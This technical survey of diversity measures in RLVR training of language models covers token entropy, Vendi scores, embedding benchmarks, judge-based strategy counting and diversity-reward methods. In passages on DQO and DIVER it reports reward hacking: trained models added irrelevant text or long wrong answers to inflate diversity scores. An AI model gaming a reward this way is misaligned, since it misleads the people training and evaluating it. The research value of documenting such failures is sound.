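Studies from 2026 differ on whether reinforcement learning lowers token entropy. Rath and colleagues found that GRPO lowered it by 0.055 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that entropy collapsed in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, falling sharply during the first 50 steps. But Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that GRPO raised token entropy from 0.378 to 0.401 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 0.100 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off.

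The experiments by Rath and by Kim differ in several ways that could matter. Rath and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics and allowed 1,024 tokens per rollout, while Kim and colleagues trained larger models on harder problems and allowed 20,480. Kim and colleagues also raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20 percent to 28 percent, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more. In the DAPO experiments, entropy fell less with a higher limit than without one.

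The disagreement with Rath and colleagues may also come from how the models reason. Kim and colleagues found that words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" appear where the next token is especially uncertain, with an average entropy of 1.34, about 3.5 times the overall average. GRPO made Qwen3-8B use more of these words when its reasoning mode was off, and its responses grew longer. Some of the rise in token entropy may therefore come from a model learning to express doubt and check its work, not necessarily from learning more approaches. The starting model also matters. Kim and colleagues trained two models with much the same GRPO settings, and token entropy rose by 0.02 in one and by 0.19 in the other. These results don't show how much each factor contributes to the disagreement, and Rath and colleagues also used different problems and rollout lengths.

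*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a correct solution. On science questions, GRPO produced lower token entropy than self-distillation. Kim and colleagues found the opposite order in mathematics, but the two results don't conflict over whether GRPO raises entropy, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared the trained models with each other, not with their starting checkpoints.

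Their results are more useful as a test of token entropy itself. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B had lower token entropy after GRPO than after self-distillation, but a higher pass@16 (83.6 versus 78.7 percent). In a second task, a model had to find a path through a graph where each valid route ran through a different chain of related words, such as birds or fruits. Counting the kinds of chain in 64 rollouts therefore directly measures how many approaches the model used. When GRPO included a reward for taking routes that other rollouts had not used, the model visited clearly more kinds of chain, but its token entropy was about the same.

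### Effective entropy

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that entropy is a poor goal for exploration because it gives wrong rollouts as much credit as right ones. There are vastly more ways to be wrong, so a bonus for entropy mostly spreads probability over errors. They propose effective entropy, which includes only correct rollouts:

effective entropy = −Σ_o r(o) π(o) log π(o),

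where π(o) is the probability of the whole rollout o, and r(o) is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If a model has two correct rollouts with probability 0.1 each, its effective entropy is 0.46, however it spreads the remaining 0.8 over errors.

Effective entropy still depends on accuracy, even though it excludes errors. It equals p, the chance of a correct rollout, times the average of −log π(o) over correct rollouts. If those rollouts are 1,000 tokens long and each token contributes 0.3, that average is about 300. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent would then raise effective entropy from 150 to 180. At 50 percent accuracy, splitting the correct rollouts evenly between two approaches instead of one would add only about 0.35. Longer correct rollouts also raise the score, because the formula sums over tokens.

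Fu and colleagues acknowledge that effective entropy mixes accuracy with diversity, and they separately tested whether rollouts used different strategies. They trained one model with ordinary GRPO and another with GRPO plus a bonus for effective entropy, then took exactly eight correct rollouts per problem from each. They grouped the rollouts for 441 MATH500 problems by embedding similarity, after checking the method against human labels. The model with the bonus averaged 2.68 groups per problem, compared with 2.31 for ordinary GRPO. This is much better evidence of diversity than a rise in effective entropy would be, because comparing equal numbers of correct rollouts removes the advantage of greater accuracy.

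The paper's other results support restricting the bonus to correct rollouts. For the 7B model, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 58.9 percent with GRPO, 59.2 percent with an ordinary entropy bonus and 61.1 percent with the effective-entropy bonus. Pass@32 was 77.2, 76.9 and 78.5 percent, respectively. However, the comparison of strategies tested the effective-entropy bonus only against ordinary GRPO, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary entropy bonus would have produced as many strategies.

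Variety among errors can still be useful on a problem the model has never solved. Every sampled rollout is wrong, so the estimate of effective entropy is zero and the bonus has no effect, but trying different answers can still help by keeping the model from repeating one mistake. Variety among errors can also show whether the model is still searching, although it is a poor measure of how many solutions the model knows.

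### When a cheap measure is enough

Token entropy is a good early warning. The model already computes the necessary probabilities when it generates rollouts, so the measure needs no extra samples, verifier or judge. The sharp fall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was visible within 50 steps, early enough to stop the run or change its settings. Such a fall is a reason to look more closely, since token entropy can also drop because a model has stopped varying its phrasing.

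The number of unique answers and answer entropy work well on problems a model has not yet solved, where they show whether it keeps repeating the same mistake. They also work for tasks with many right answers, such as graph colouring, if the count includes only correct rollouts and each model contributes the same number of them.

Distinct-n and Self-BLEU are most informative when they show almost no diversity, because rollouts that are nearly word-for-word copies can't contain many different approaches. When these measures show high diversity, the rollouts might still all use the same approach in different words.

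## Vendi scores: an effective number of different outputs

Counts of distinct answers, equations or strings of words treat any two of them as either the same or different. The Vendi score uses degrees of similarity instead. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapted it from ecology, where researchers express diversity as an effective number of species. A forest with ten species, one of them dominant, may be only as diverse as a forest with three equally common species, in which case its effective number is three. The Vendi score gives an effective number of outputs in the same sense, without anyone having to sort the outputs into kinds first.

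### From similarities to a score

For a set of n outputs, the calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a kernel, a function that gives each pair of outputs a similarity, with 1 for identical outputs. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
2. Write the similarities into a matrix K with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K/n, written λ_1 to λ_n. Each one measures how much of the set lies along one independent direction of variation.
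4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential: Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i).

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in the entropy formula. If two of three solutions have similarity s and the third is unrelated to both, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and 1/3.

| Similarity s | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 3.00 |
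| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.167, 0.333 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.633, 0.033, 0.333 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.667, 0, 0.333 | 1.89 |

At s = 1 there are two kinds of solution, but one appears twice as often as the other, so the score is 1.89. Without the extra copy, it would be 2. A model can therefore lower its Vendi score by producing another correct solution that repeats an earlier one.

The kernel must be positive semidefinite, meaning K never has a negative eigenvalue. Cosine similarity meets this condition, but verdicts from a judge may not. If a judge decides that solutions A and B are the same and B and C are the same, but A and C have nothing in common, K has an eigenvalue of −0.41. The score is then undefined because a negative number has no real logarithm.

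### What the score guarantees

Friedman and Dieng prove that the score is 1 if all n outputs are identical and n if every pair has similarity 0. They also prove that the score doesn't depend on the order of the outputs, and that merging identical outputs and adding their weights leaves it unchanged. For example, 90 copies of one solution and 10 of an unrelated one score 1.38, the same as one copy of each with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

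The last property concerns sets that split into groups with no similarity between them. If group g holds a share w_g of the outputs,

score of the whole set = exp(−Σ_g w_g log w_g) × Π_g (score of group g)^(w_g).

In the example with s = 0.9, the similar pair scores 1.22 on its own and the third solution scores 1. Their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the combined score is 1.89 × 1.22^(2/3) = 2.16, as in the table.

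The Vendi score is the exponential of answer entropy if the kernel is 1 for rollouts with the same final answer and 0 otherwise. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves that the nonzero eigenvalues are then the shares of the different answers. The eight handshake attempts with an answer entropy of 1.21 have a Vendi score of 3.36, most of which comes from wrong answers.

### Mean pairwise distance

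A simpler measure is mean pairwise distance, the average of 1 minus the similarity over all pairs of outputs. One of Friedman and Dieng's two objections to it is that it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. For a large set split evenly among unrelated kinds, the mean distance is about 0.50 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.88 with eight, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8.

Mean pairwise distance also depends only on the average similarity, not on which outputs are similar to which. Suppose each solution to the handshake problem either counts pairs or adds up arrivals, and is written either in full sentences or as a list. Let two solutions have similarity 1 if they share both approach and layout, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither.

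| Four solutions | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Each approach once in sentences and once as a list | 0.67 | 2.83 |
| Two that count pairs in sentences, two that add arrivals in a list | 0.67 | 2.00 |

The first set contains four different combinations and the second only two, but the mean pairwise distance is the same for both. The two perfect matches in the second set add as much similarity as the four half-matches in the first.

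However, mean pairwise distance has one advantage over the Vendi score. Its expected value does not depend on how many outputs are drawn from the model, and drawing more makes the estimate more precise.

### Giving more weight to rare or common kinds

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi score to a family with a setting q, called the order:

Vendi score of order q = (Σ_i λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The ordinary Vendi score is the limit of the formula as q approaches 1. At q = 0, the formula counts the nonzero eigenvalues, so a kind that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times. As q grows, common kinds count for more, and as q approaches infinity, the score approaches 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

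Suppose one model divides its correct rollouts evenly among four unrelated solutions. Another uses one of those solutions in 90 percent of its correct rollouts and each of the other three in 3.3 percent.

| Order q | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.23 |
| Infinite | 4.00 | 1.11 |

The score never rises as the order q increases. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. Low orders are suited to testing whether a model can still reach rare solutions, and high orders to testing whether it keeps repeating itself.

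Low orders also magnify small differences between near-copies. In the three-solution example, lowering the similarity of the matching pair from 1 to 0.9 raises the order-2 score from 1.80 to 1.95, but the order-0.5 score from 1.94 to 2.42. If the pair differs only in phrasing, a low order counts more of that difference as diversity.

The order-2 score has its own name, the Rényi kernel entropy score or RKE, and it needs no eigenvalues:

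RKE = n² / Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, x_j)²,

where k(x_i, x_j) is the similarity of outputs i and j. If the kernel is 1 for the same solution and 0 otherwise, RKE is 1 divided by the chance that two draws from the set, with replacement, give the same solution. It is therefore closely related to PCMD, the chance that two correct rollouts differ. In a large sample, RKE equals 1/(1 − PCMD), so a PCMD of 0.75 corresponds to an effective number of four.

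### A larger sample gives a higher score

A Vendi score is hard to interpret without the number of outputs it was computed from. Even if every pair of a model's outputs has similarity 0.9, the score rises as the model produces more of them.

| Outputs | Vendi score | RKE | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 2.23 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
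| 1,024 | 2.77 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

One large eigenvalue represents what all the outputs have in common and stays close to 0.9. As outputs are added, the remaining 0.1 spreads over more and smaller eigenvalues, which raises the entropy.

The effect matters most when only correct solutions are scored. Suppose two models each make 32 attempts, and one is right 8 times and the other every time. Even if the correct solutions are as similar to one another in one set as in the other, the two sets could score 1.60 and 1.92. The more accurate model would appear more diverse only because it contributed more solutions, so the comparison should use the same number of correct solutions from each model.

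RKE is steadier in this table because squaring makes the tiny eigenvalues negligible, but it can also depend heavily on sample size. If a model chooses evenly among 20 unrelated solutions, RKE averages about 6 for a sample of 8 outputs and about 13 for a sample of 32. It approaches 20 only in much larger samples.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, studied how many outputs the score needs before it settles, which depends on the kernel. With cosine similarity, K/n has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the embedding has dimensions, so the score cannot keep growing indefinitely. They prove that a sample size proportional to the number of dimensions is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor in their error bound. On ImageNet photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images.

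A Gaussian kernel has no such limit. It gives two outputs at distance r the similarity exp(−r²/(2σ²)), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With this kernel, the ImageNet score was still growing at 20,000 images. Ospanov and Farnia found the same contrast in paragraphs GPT-4 had written about 100 countries, where the cosine score leveled off quickly and the Gaussian score kept rising.

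As a remedy, Ospanov and Farnia propose the truncated Vendi score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, divides the sum of the rest equally among them, and computes the entropy as before. In the three-solution example with s = 0.9 and t = 2, the eigenvalues become 0.65 and 0.35, and the score falls from 2.16 to 1.91. They prove that, for any kernel, the truncated score converges with a sample size proportional to t. They also prove that RKE converges for any kernel without truncation, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

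These guarantees are of little use with only 32 rollouts per problem. Text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a cosine score computed from 32 outputs is far from its limit. The bound for RKE is also uninformative, because at 95 percent confidence it allows an error of up to 1.92 in 1/√RKE, which always lies between 0 and 1. Scores from small sets can still be used to compare models if the sets are the same size, but they describe those sets, not everything the models could produce.

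### The kernel decides what counts as different

The same four handshake solutions can have several different Vendi scores. One example is the set in which two approaches are each written once in sentences and once as a list, and all four solutions reach 45.

| The kernel compares | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Final answers | 1.00 |
| Approaches | 2.00 |
| Layouts | 2.00 |
| Approaches and layouts, equally weighted | 2.83 |
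| Exact wording | 4.00 |

Each score is correct for its kernel. "An effective number of 2.83" is therefore incomplete until the reader knows what the kernel compares.

*VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) shows that agents trained to maximise a Vendi score learn different kinds of diversity depending on the kernel. Its agents are points that move in a flat square, not language models, and each one learns eight ways of moving. When the kernel compared the directions of the paths' average positions, the paths fanned out at different angles. When it compared where the points of each path lay, the paths moved apart. When it compared how widely the paths spread, the agent learned some compact paths and some wide ones.

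With embeddings, choosing a kernel means choosing both an embedding model and a formula that turns vectors into similarities. A Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ alone can determine the result. For eight outputs whose embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 for every pair, the Vendi score is 1.57 with σ = 1, 2.53 with σ = 0.6 and 8.00 with σ = 0.1. The same near-copies can therefore count as fewer than two outputs or as eight completely different ones. Ospanov and Farnia used σ = 0.6 for their text and σ = 30 for ImageNet, because suitable values depend on the embedding.

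Cosine similarity has no bandwidth, but the eigenvalues for two outputs depend only on the size of their similarity, not its sign. A pair with cosine −1 therefore scores 1, the same as two identical outputs. This seldom matters for raw text embeddings, whose similarities are mostly positive, but it can matter after a researcher subtracts an average from the embeddings.

### A benchmark for diversity measures

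*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* introduced a benchmark, EmbDivBench, to test whether a Vendi score computed on text embeddings follows real differences in diversity, and used it to test 21 measures. Each series in the benchmark has five test collections that differ in only one of variety, balance or disparity. A measure is scored on how well it orders the collections in each series, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse, averaged over five repetitions.

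Half of the benchmark uses simulated points, grouped into clusters, in place of text embeddings. The other half uses sentences from Wikipedia, categorized by article topic. To vary balance, the collections range from one with 50 equally common topics to one where a single topic has half of the sentences. To vary disparity, the number of topics stays at 50, but they come from ten broad domains in the least diverse collection and from 50 in the most diverse.

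On simulated data, the Vendi score ranked the collections correctly by variety, balance and disparity at all five embedding sizes tested, from 256 to 4,096 dimensions. On real text, its correlation with the correct order averaged 0.77 across the three properties. A typical error was therefore about as large as swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in a series of five, which gives a correlation of 0.80. The measures as a group did worst on disparity.

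| Measure | Average correlation on real text |
|---|---|
| Graph entropy: how evenly each text's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia: how far texts lie from the centres of their clusters | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance: average distance to the nearest other text | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | 0.77 |

Mean pairwise distance did worse than the Vendi score on every property in both halves, and its average correlation was about half as high on real text as on simulated data. The paper advises against using it and recommends graph entropy as the best single choice, with the Vendi score as a second choice that takes less compute. However, the paper computes graph entropy as a sum over all texts, so the values can't be compared between sets of different sizes.

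The real-text results also depend on the embedding model. With a model trained to represent writing style, the measures no longer followed differences in topic. Some rankings changed even between models that represent meaning. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with the main embedding model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but not variety with a third.

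EmbDivBench is good evidence that the Vendi score can rank large collections, but weak evidence about how it performs on rollouts. Every collection contained 10,000 sentences, which was enough for the cosine score to stabilize, and because the size was fixed, the benchmark could not show how the score depends on the number of outputs. Comparisons of RLVR models typically use 8 to 256 long solutions to one problem. Wikipedia topics such as prisons and materials science also differ in vocabulary far more than two approaches to the same problem do. The benchmark does not show whether embeddings can tell such approaches apart, which requires a comparison with human labels.

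### Correct and incorrect outputs

The Vendi score does not measure correctness, so eight unrelated mistakes score 8 while eight identical correct solutions score 1. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise pairing it with a separate measure of quality. On problems with a verifier, it is better to score only the correct rollouts, but each set being compared must then contain the same number of them.

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used the score in this filtered way in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*. They tested whether a model gains more from reinforcement learning if it first learns several approaches to each problem. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems with heuristics from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or solving a simpler problem first. For each problem and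 heuristic, they kept the solution that followed the heuristic best among those with correct answers. They fine-tuned the model on 1 to 64 solutions per problem, then trained it with GRPO. The table gives Vendi scores for the fine-tuning data and, in the last two columns, the model's accuracy after GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Solutions per problem | Vendi score | pass@64 (%) | pass@1 (%) |
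|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | – | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 43.0 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| 8 | 7.44 | 44.1 | 16.8 |
| 16 | 13.81 | 48.1 | 18.4 |
| 32 | 24.16 | 45.2 | 17.3 |
| 64 | 40.56 | 47.6 | 17.9 |

The Vendi score rose with each increase in the number of solutions per problem, but pass@64 did not rise steadily with it. Pass@64 was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO at two, four or eight solutions per problem, rose sharply at 16, and fell again at 32. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 did best because GRPO drew 16 rollouts per problem, enough for one group to include most of the approaches the model had learned. A second model, trained with groups of eight, did best with eight solutions per problem on three of four benchmarks, which fits this explanation.

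The table can't show that diversity caused the gains, because the amount of data grew too. Each model trained for the same number of steps, but the batches were 32 times larger with 64 solutions per problem than with two. A separate experiment kept the number of training examples at 7,408. Training on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems led to results after GRPO that were about 7 percent better, in relative terms, than training on one solution to each of 7,408 problems. This is better evidence that learning several approaches helps, and it does not depend on the Vendi score.

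The size of the scores also has to be interpreted with care. Embeddings of a problem together with its solution are all similar because they share the problem, so RRV and colleagues subtracted each problem's average embedding before computing cosines. This also removes whatever the solutions have in common. If all 65 solutions they generated for a problem had pairwise similarity 0.9, 16 of them would score 1.76 on the original embeddings but 15.97 after subtracting the average of all 65. A score of 13.81 for 16 solutions therefore doesn't mean that the data contained nearly 14 different approaches, and is more useful for comparing datasets processed in the same way. Solutions from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, scored 10.95 with 16 per problem, and a model trained on them had lower pass@64 after GRPO than one trained on its own solutions.

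They also tested variety without correctness by building datasets in which the solutions followed the heuristics but ended in wrong answers. With these datasets, more approaches made the model worse after GRPO, and it fell below ordinary GRPO on all six benchmarks. An unfiltered Vendi score could not have predicted this, because it depends only on how the solutions differ.

Many open-ended tasks have no verifier that could act as a filter. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) works on such tasks, including creative writing and research ideas. Its method, MoDA, asks one model to answer the same prompt in six numbered roles. Each response earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold set by the starting model's own answers, it also earns a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five responses. The reward does not use the Vendi score, so the score is a partly separate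 check, though both rely on text embeddings.

With the model's reasoning mode off, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average Vendi score over four tasks from 2.01 to 3.90. Variety also increased by a direct count. In 100 responses to a request to name a shade of blue, there were 18 different shades before training and 40 after.

The relation between the Vendi score and quality varied by task. The next table shows three of the tasks, again with reasoning off. DARLING is a rival method whose reward multiplies quality by diversity. Each task has its own quality scale, so quality values are comparable only within a task.

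| Task | Measure | Qwen3-8B | DARLING | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (open-ended prompts) | Vendi score | 2.36 | 2.96 | 4.19 |
| | Quality | 4.58 | 5.24 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses from data) | Vendi score | 1.91 | 2.48 | 4.91 |
| | Quality | 4.03 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| PreScience (future research papers) | Vendi score | 1.94 | 4.73 | 2.10 |
| | Quality | 4.25 | 2.33 | 3.96 |

On PreScience, DARLING had by far the highest Vendi score and by far the lowest quality. Choosing a model by Vendi score alone would therefore select the one with the worst proposals. On NoveltyBench, both methods improved quality as well as diversity, so a high score does not imply poor outputs either.

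The MoDA variant trained only for diversity was the most diverse. It was also the least accurate on seven general benchmarks when it answered without a role, and its accuracy collapsed when it answered in the numbered roles. The complete method did best on those benchmarks, averaging 73.2 percent compared with 62.9 percent for Qwen3-8B. But it gave those answers without a role, while the paper measured diversity on responses written in the roles. The benchmark results therefore show that training preserved the model's ordinary abilities. Only the quality scores for each task show whether the varied responses were good.

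## Different wording or different strategy

An embedding or a count of distinct equations can measure variety of approach only if it separates solutions by strategy and not by wording. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked several common measures against human judgments in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They then used a language model as a judge to see how RLVR changes the number of approaches a model uses, including when the training method rewards diversity.

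### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structure that frames the problem, such as an auxiliary function or a direct substitution
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or a classical geometric argument.

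Differences in wording, notation, layout or level of detail do not count.

To see whether people could apply this definition, Lee and colleagues took 20 problems from the MATH dataset and four pairs of correct, model-written solutions to each. They chose the pairs so that half, in their own judgment, shared an approach. Seventeen graduate students with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs. Each pair received two labels, which matched for 64 of the 80 pairs (80 percent), and Lee and colleagues settled the other 16 themselves.

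With half the pairs in each category, two people who guessed would agree about half the time, so 80 percent is only about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Agreement was 91 percent in algebra but 67 percent in geometry and in counting and probability. Fu and colleagues got closer agreement when they had two annotators with mathematical training label 600 pairs. It was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They defined a strategy as a shared plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, and either that definition or the annotators' training may explain the difference.

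### Shared set-up and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues first compared the human labels with two simple measures, the share of word pairs that two solutions do not have in common and the cosine distance between their embeddings. Both measures were sometimes larger for two versions of the same approach than for two different approaches.

One cause is text that most correct solutions to a problem share. In an example from the paper, the task is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides 9, 12 and 15. All six correct solutions first calculate that the bisector cuts the opposite side into lengths of 5 and 4. One then uses Stewart's theorem, another the law of cosines, and the other four a standard formula that does not need those two lengths. The step that distinguishes the strategies is a small part of each text.

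To measure this overlap, Lee and colleagues calculated the share of a problem's correct solutions that contained each word, then averaged these shares over all the words in those solutions. The median across problems was 61.2 percent. On problems above the median, both measures were much worse at separating approaches. Each half of the problems contained only about ten, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

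The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers generated rewrites that kept a solution's approach but changed local wording or notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These small changes left solutions with the same approach farther apart than original solutions with different approaches. Also changing the overall presentation from compact to wordy made little further difference. The test shows that rewording can distort the measures, but not how often a model rewords its solutions this much without being asked.

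Embeddings can work better in a method designed to group solutions by approach. Fu and colleagues removed the final answers, grouped the solutions to each problem by embedding similarity, and tested the method on held-out pairs labelled by humans. Of the pairs the method flagged, 88 percent were correct, and it found 84 percent of the pairs it should have flagged. Lee and colleagues used different problems and a different embedding model, so the two results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that raw embedding distance is a poor measure of approach, but that a grouping method with a tested cutoff may be adequate for the kind of solutions it was tested on.

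### Sorting solutions with a model judge

Lee and colleagues wanted labels for thousands of solutions, so they used GPT-5.2 to group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. Early versions of the instructions produced too many groups because the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or checking steps. The final instructions tell it to merge solutions whenever a difference is ambiguous or mostly about presentation.

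The judge matched the final human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs, or 85 percent. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which both annotators had agreed, but only six of the 16 disputed pairs, where the researchers made the final ruling. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested as a second judge, also matched 68 labels, 57 on the agreed pairs and 11 on the disputed ones. Both judges are much better on clear differences than on borderline ones, and they differ on where the boundary lies.

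The human check also covers only pairs of solutions, while the main results depend on the judge sorting up to 64. The judge sorts them in batches of at most eight, then compares one representative from each group. If a representative goes into the wrong group, every solution it represents goes with it. Sorting one trained model's solutions to 150 problems costs about $7, so a second judge is affordable.

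Many problems have too few approaches for measuring variety of approach to be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, could carry out. About 33 percent of the MATH training problems and 49 percent of OlympiadBench qualified, but only nine of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K did. A study that measures variety of approach on GSM8K is therefore likely to find little variety, whichever models it compares.

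### Telling two approaches from three

With the judge's labels, Lee and colleagues could test more measures on more solutions. They compared pairs of sets, each containing four correct solutions, and counted how often each measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. Guessing would be right half the time. The five measures were word-pair distance, Self-BLEU, cosine distance, the share of distinct equations, and Reasoning Path Divergence, which uses a language model to break solutions into steps and compares the steps' embeddings.

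All five measures were good at telling sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but much less reliable at telling two from three, or three from four. The same was true for solutions from three base models, for sets of six, and with other embedding models. When Lee and colleagues compared single pairs instead of sets, the elaborate step-by-step measure did no better than counting shared word pairs, and cosine distance did worst.

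Part of the drop occurs because several of these measures average over pairs of solutions. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs whose solutions use different approaches changes much more in the easy comparison.

| Comparison | How the four solutions split | Pairs with different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 4, or 2 + 2 | 0 or 4 of 6 |
| Two or three | 2 + 2, or 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 or 5 of 6 |
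| Three or four | 2 + 1 + 1, or 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 or 6 of 6 |

A perfect distance would still rank every set correctly, so the mistakes come from errors in the distances. The same errors cause more mistakes in the harder comparisons because the signal there is only a quarter as large. A Vendi score, which Lee and colleagues did not test, might lose less of the signal. With a perfect kernel, it would rise from 1 to 2, then to 2.83, and then to 4. Errors by the judge also matter more in the harder comparisons, which depend on finer distinctions.

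This failure matters for RLVR because trained models often use one to three approaches per problem. A measure that distinguishes one approach from two may detect complete collapse but miss a drop from three to two.

### Whether more approaches help

Lee and colleagues also tested whether using varied approaches helps when a model gets several attempts. They had each model solve each problem by following plans written by GPT-5.2, then compared sets of 16 solutions based on one plan with sets of 16 based on four. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first when only the most common answer in a set counts, then when one correct solution in the set is enough.

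| Model | Majority vote, one plan | Majority vote, four plans | pass@16, one plan | pass@16, four plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 58.1 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 45.0 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 |

The gain in pass@16 comes from dividing the attempts among different plans. If one plan succeeds half the time and another never does, picking one at random and using it for all four attempts solves the problem with probability 0.47, while making two attempts with each solves it with probability 0.75. Whenever plans differ in how often they work, a mixture has a higher pass@N than a single plan chosen at random.

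The benefit was smaller when the model had to think of the plans itself, with GPT-4o-mini's pass@16 rising from 84.6 to 86.7 percent. The model must also be able to carry out the alternatives. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches, and another to write three versions of the same approach. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not, the gain was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

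### Rewarding different text, equations or embeddings

Several training methods add a reward for diversity to try to preserve this benefit. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, which gives each correct rollout a bonus for differing from the others in its group. The textual version measures the difference as 1 minus the BLEU overlap, averaged over the other rollouts. The equation version uses the share of a rollout's equations that no other rollout contains.

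DIVER gives no bonus to wrong rollouts. When Hu and colleagues gave it to all rollouts, the responses became far longer and test accuracy fell, because writing long, wrong text is an easy way to be different. With the restriction in place, DIVER reached a pass@32 of 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, which is 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, above a method that tries to preserve token entropy. DIVER also kept its own textual and equation scores high during training, as can be expected of a method that rewards them.

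*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) proposes DQO, which rewards diversity among embeddings. DQO arranges the similarities between a group's responses in a matrix and uses its determinant, which measures the volume that the embeddings span. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 if they are unrelated, 0.19 if s is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical. A single duplicate makes the determinant for the whole group zero and its logarithm infinitely negative, so DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix before taking the logarithm of the determinant.

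Chen and colleagues chose the determinant because a model can raise mean pairwise distance by alternating between two distant clusters. They showed this by training models to recommend a city to visit and asking each for 100 recommendations. The model trained with GRPO named Tokyo 97 times. With a reward for mean pairwise distance, two cities made up 85 of the 100. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, though seven of them only once.

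On GSM8K, DQO reached a pass@10 of 91.2 percent, compared with 87.9 percent for GRPO, and produced more varied wording. But a rival method with a token-entropy bonus reached 92.6 percent with less varied wording, so more diverse text did not always mean a higher pass@10 in this study. Chen and colleagues also report that when only the final answer determined quality, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text to increase its diversity score. They therefore used a separate reward model to judge quality, even in mathematics.

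### Approach coverage after training

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with GRPO, DQO and both versions of DIVER. They measured approach coverage, which is the expected number of different approaches in a set of 16 correct solutions. Unlike cover@n, this needs no list of human solutions. It is calculated in the same way as UCC@k, except that the judge forms the groups and the draws include only correct rollouts.

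Suppose that of 40 correct rollouts, 30 use one approach, 9 use a second and 1 uses a third. A random set of 16 is certain to include the first approach, almost certain to include the second, and has a 40 percent chance of including the third, so coverage, the expected number of approaches in the set, is 2.40. Coverage is measured on sets of 16 correct rollouts for every model, so a more accurate model doesn't score higher just because it has more of them.

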